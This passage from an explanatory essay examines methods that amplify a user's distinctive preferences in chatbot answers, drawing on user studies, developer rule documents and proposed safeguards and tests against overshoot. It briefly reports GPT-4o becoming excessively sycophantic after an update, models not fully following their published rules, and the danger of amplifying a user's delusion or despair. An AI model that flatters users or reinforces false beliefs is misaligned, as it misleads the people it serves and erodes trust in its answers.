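The cuisine question comes from a two-part study of ordinary personalization. In the first part, Wang and colleagues showed each of 1,200 Americans 20 questions from a set of 60 and asked which a chatbot should personalize. Sixty-six percent wanted a personalized answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?", compared with 21% for a request to write a short piece of code. People wanted personalization for 48% of subjective questions and 34% of objective ones.

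Participants wanted the chatbot to consider their race or gender for only a minority of questions. Black participants wanted it to consider race for 16.7% of questions, and White participants for 11.1%. Women wanted it to consider gender for 23.0%, and men for 19.9%.

| Worry | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers will be too generic | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Answers will stereotype me | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

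Black people and women worried more about both problems. The title calls this a double bind because they get answers written for someone else without personalization and are exposed to stereotypes with it. The question's wording may have raised the figures in the first row for some participants, who read in it that internet users tend to be wealthier, more suburban, and Asian or White.

In the second part, 800 people pasted 13 standard questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts in April and May 2025. The answers differed little by race or gender. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women. Their film recommendations hardly varied by gender, although 37% of people had wanted them to. Gemini's suggestions for credit cards and neighbourhoods differed by gender, and there was preliminary evidence that women got cards with slightly lower fees and neighbourhoods with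 slightly lower incomes.

Wang and colleagues also report that chatbots personalized most kinds of recommendation more than users wanted, with cuisines and dating apps as the exceptions. This finding is less certain because they counted recommendations outside the five most common as personalized, so a chatbot that varied its answers at random would also score highly. Random variation can't explain why chatbots personalized cuisines less than users wanted.

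In tests with invented users, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* every time the prompt included "Keep in mind that I am Black", compared with 6% of the time for White users. Only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, got that recommendation. Context Steering and MIPO rely on similar short descriptions of users, so they may amplify differences that a model would hardly show with a real person's account.

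Assistants can avoid the double bind by amplifying only what users have said or done themselves. For example, an assistant could suggest more Ethiopian recipes because a user has asked for them twice, but not because the user's name sounds Ethiopian. Users who want their background to count can say so, and can limit it to food or books.

### From style to delusion

A contrast formula treats all differences alike, but the case for strengthening some is much stronger than for others. The weights below are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

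| Difference | Example | Reasonable contrast weight |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Likes blunt answers | 0, or slightly more if the model underuses it |
| Knowledge level | Has just met probability | 0 |
| Taste | Loves obscure horror films | Above 0 if the user asks for it |
| Values | Draws on religious faith | 0 |
| Factual beliefs | Thinks the moon landings were faked | −1 for the facts |
| Distress or delusion | Sees coded messages in adverts | None: needs a different response |

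Style seems the safest thing to amplify, but people's preferred style changes with the situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews studies of how people want assistants to communicate, and in most of them no single style was always best, because people's needs varied with the task, the circumstances and what they already knew. In one study, a formal chatbot seemed more appropriate only when it asked for someone's medical history. Someone who likes jokes in chats about films may therefore not want them when hearing about a test result.

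An answer should match what the user knows, and exaggerating how much or how little that is makes the answer worse. A seventh grader needs an explanation written for seventh graders, and amplifying their difference from the average adult would make it too simple. Mistakes about taste do little harm. A horror fan who gets too obscure a recommendation can turn the film off after ten minutes and ask for something else.

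An assistant should reflect a user's values accurately. Someone grieving may want a reply that draws on their faith, which a typical model rarely offers, and amplifying this difference is a good way to correct the omission. But amplifying it beyond the user's own position would give a moderately religious person answers written for a devout one. On political questions, going too far would also leave out arguments the user might have found convincing.

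A user's false belief, however unusual, should not change the facts in an answer, but it can change how the assistant explains them. For example, an assistant that knows someone doubts the moon landings can start with the photographs that person finds suspicious.

Signs of distress or delusion are the most dangerous differences to amplify. They are rare, so the 1/s limit gives almost no protection. If one user in 10,000 holds a particular delusion, a contrast weight of 1 can make an answer that supports it up to 10,000 times as likely. A method that learns from the user's writing would also treat despair as part of their style. The assistant needs to notice these differences to respond well, but it should not answer a despairing message with a more despairing one. No published test of a contrast method appears to have included users who show these signs.

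### Limits from governments and developers

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argue in *Personalisation within bounds* (2024) that a model trained on pooled feedback can't represent the full range of people's preferences and values. They therefore favour personalization, but they also list risks such as polarization and propose limits at three levels. National and international rules would apply to every model, companies would add their own restrictions, and users could adjust whatever remained. In this scheme, users could choose a contrast weight for their taste in films but not for medical facts.

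AI companies already publish rules of the second kind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, divides default rules by how users can change them (OpenAI, 2025). Hints, including a user's history, can override the defaults called guidelines. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. Other defaults change only if a user or developer explicitly asks. A contrast method that works from a user's history supplies only hints, so under these rules it could adjust tone but not the stricter defaults. OpenAI also asks its models not to change their position merely to agree with a user, and to keep the facts the same however someone phrases a question.

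Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to avoid flattery and to give balanced information on contested political questions. Users can request crude language or harsher feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. That condition matters for contrast methods because a user's long history of declining such suggestions would look like a stable preference.

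Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. In OpenAI's tests covering the whole Model Spec, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Ways to limit the contrast

The simplest safeguard is to keep the shared reward and cap the amplified deviation. In the wordplay example, the population baseline puts the accurate, plain answer 8 points above the inaccurate, witty one. If no answer can gain or lose more than 3.9 points from the deviation, two answers' deviations can differ by at most 7.8 points, so the accurate answer still scores higher whatever the contrast weight or the user's tastes. The drawback is that a legitimate preference stronger than 3.9 points won't be fully met.

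A tight enough cap can also keep an extreme ratio from dominating the tilted distribution. The seventh grader's description made the dice example 4 times as likely and the hamster fable 100 times as likely, so the fable got almost all of the probability at w = 10. If the formula treats every ratio above 4 as 4, the dice example gets 99.5% even at that weight, but with a cap of 10, the fable still gets 98%.

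Capping the deviation doesn't help if its estimated direction is wrong. Developers can reduce this risk by shrinking noisy estimates before amplifying them, and they can correct for preference overlap so that training doesn't penalize what everyone wants. Other people's data can't replace the user's own. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports that learning from a population can identify the dimensions on which people differ, but not which direction a given user prefers.

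Another safeguard is to reward specificity only when personalization beats no personalization. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, do this in a system called ENOUGH, which uses contrast to choose what the model reads about a user. It adds past records to the prompt one at a time and decides after each whether to stop. Its training uses two comparisons:

1. How much more likely does the chosen profile make the user's real text than an empty profile does?
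2. How much more does each record help than a similar record from another person?

ENOUGH gives a profile credit for specificity only if the profile also improves the score compared with no history. Suppose a misleading record lowers the score by 0.4, and a second record from the same user raises it by 0.3, where a stranger's would have raised it by 0.1. The second record helps more than the stranger's, but the user's two records together still leave the score 0.1 lower than with no history, so the profile gets no credit for specificity.

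Liu and colleagues tested this on six tasks, such as tagging films and writing headlines, and ENOUGH beat eight other ways of selecting records on all of them. When they instead gave the model a fixed number of records, increasing that number from five to ten raised the share of cases in which the history did harm from 23.2% to 31.7%. Much of the benefit of history didn't depend on the records being the user's own. The user's records raised the log probability of the real text by 0.041 per token, and matched records from other people raised it by 0.024. As with DPL and C-BPO, the target was the user's own past behaviour, so the tests can't show whether people would prefer the results.

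Letting users set the strength of amplification would allow for differences that no developer can foresee, but many people don't use or understand the controls they have. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 68% of ChatGPT users didn't know its memory feature existed, including 55% of those with saved memories. After reading about the feature, 91% said they would use it, but by the end of the study only 26% wanted to keep personalization on. The researchers had asked everyone to turn it on, so some of the others may have been returning to their usual setting.

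A single slider also gives users only crude control. One participant in *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) objected that what a number means depends on how the chatbot and the user each understand the preference. Another wanted personalization for some things and not others. When Wang and colleagues asked people to write instructions for a chatbot, 22% wanted no personalization at work, and 9% wanted it only at work. Examples would probably work better than numbers. An assistant could show three versions of an answer, each personalized to a different degree, and let the user pick one for work and one for leisure.

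User control protects users least against flattery, because people preferred chatbots that validated them and thought those chatbots were unbiased. User control is therefore better suited to style and taste than to advice about a quarrel.

### Testing for overshoot

A developer can measure overshoot by comparing the assistant's answers with the user's own choices on the same scale. For directness, the steps would be:

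1. Ask many users to choose between answers to the same prompts, and rate how direct their choices are.
2. Use the average over all users as the population baseline, not the model's default answer.
3. Measure how far each user's choices and the assistant's answers for that user lie from the baseline.
4. Divide the second distance by the first.

If the baseline is 5, the user's choices average 6 and the assistant's answers average 7, the result is 2, so the assistant has doubled the user's difference from the baseline. A result of 1 means the assistant matches the user, and anything lower means it is too close to the baseline.

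For a single user, this ratio is unreliable if the user is close to the baseline, because it divides by a small and noisy number. Fitting one line through all users is more stable, but noise then hides overshoot. If half of the variation in users' measured differences is noise, as with four ratings in the earlier example, an assistant that doubles everyone's true difference will appear to match them perfectly. Splitting each user's choices into two random halves avoids this:

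overshoot = covariance(answers, first half) / covariance(second half, first half)

The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it cancels out on average. Neither half can include choices that the assistant learned from.

The developer should also compare the spread of the answers with the spread of the user's choices. As in the bell-curve examples, contrast can remove half of the variety a person likes while leaving the average almost unchanged. The developer should report results separately for users far from the baseline, because a single weight amplifies rare tastes most.

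These measurements show whether an answer goes further than the user's choices, but not whether the user minds. To find out, researchers could generate answers to a user's real requests at several contrast weights, such as −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and show them to the user unlabelled and in random order. *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024) similarly suggests showing people responses slightly above and below the preferences they stated.

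Evaluators should ask people which answer they would rather have received, not which is most personalized, because ratings of personalization kept rising at strengths well above those that matched users' writing. For the same reason, testing whether people can spot personalization, as *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* did with 34 participants, isn't enough. Someone other than the user should check the facts, since users can't tell whether a witty answer about an unfamiliar subject is wrong.

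The test would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% to 45% preference between two weights, and more if each person makes several. If users prefer the weight at which the overshoot measure is close to 1, contrast is restoring something the model had lost. If they prefer answers well beyond their own earlier choices, they may like the novelty, enjoy the flattery or want to be more distinctive than they had managed to be alone. Repeating the comparison after a month of ordinary use would help rule out novelty.
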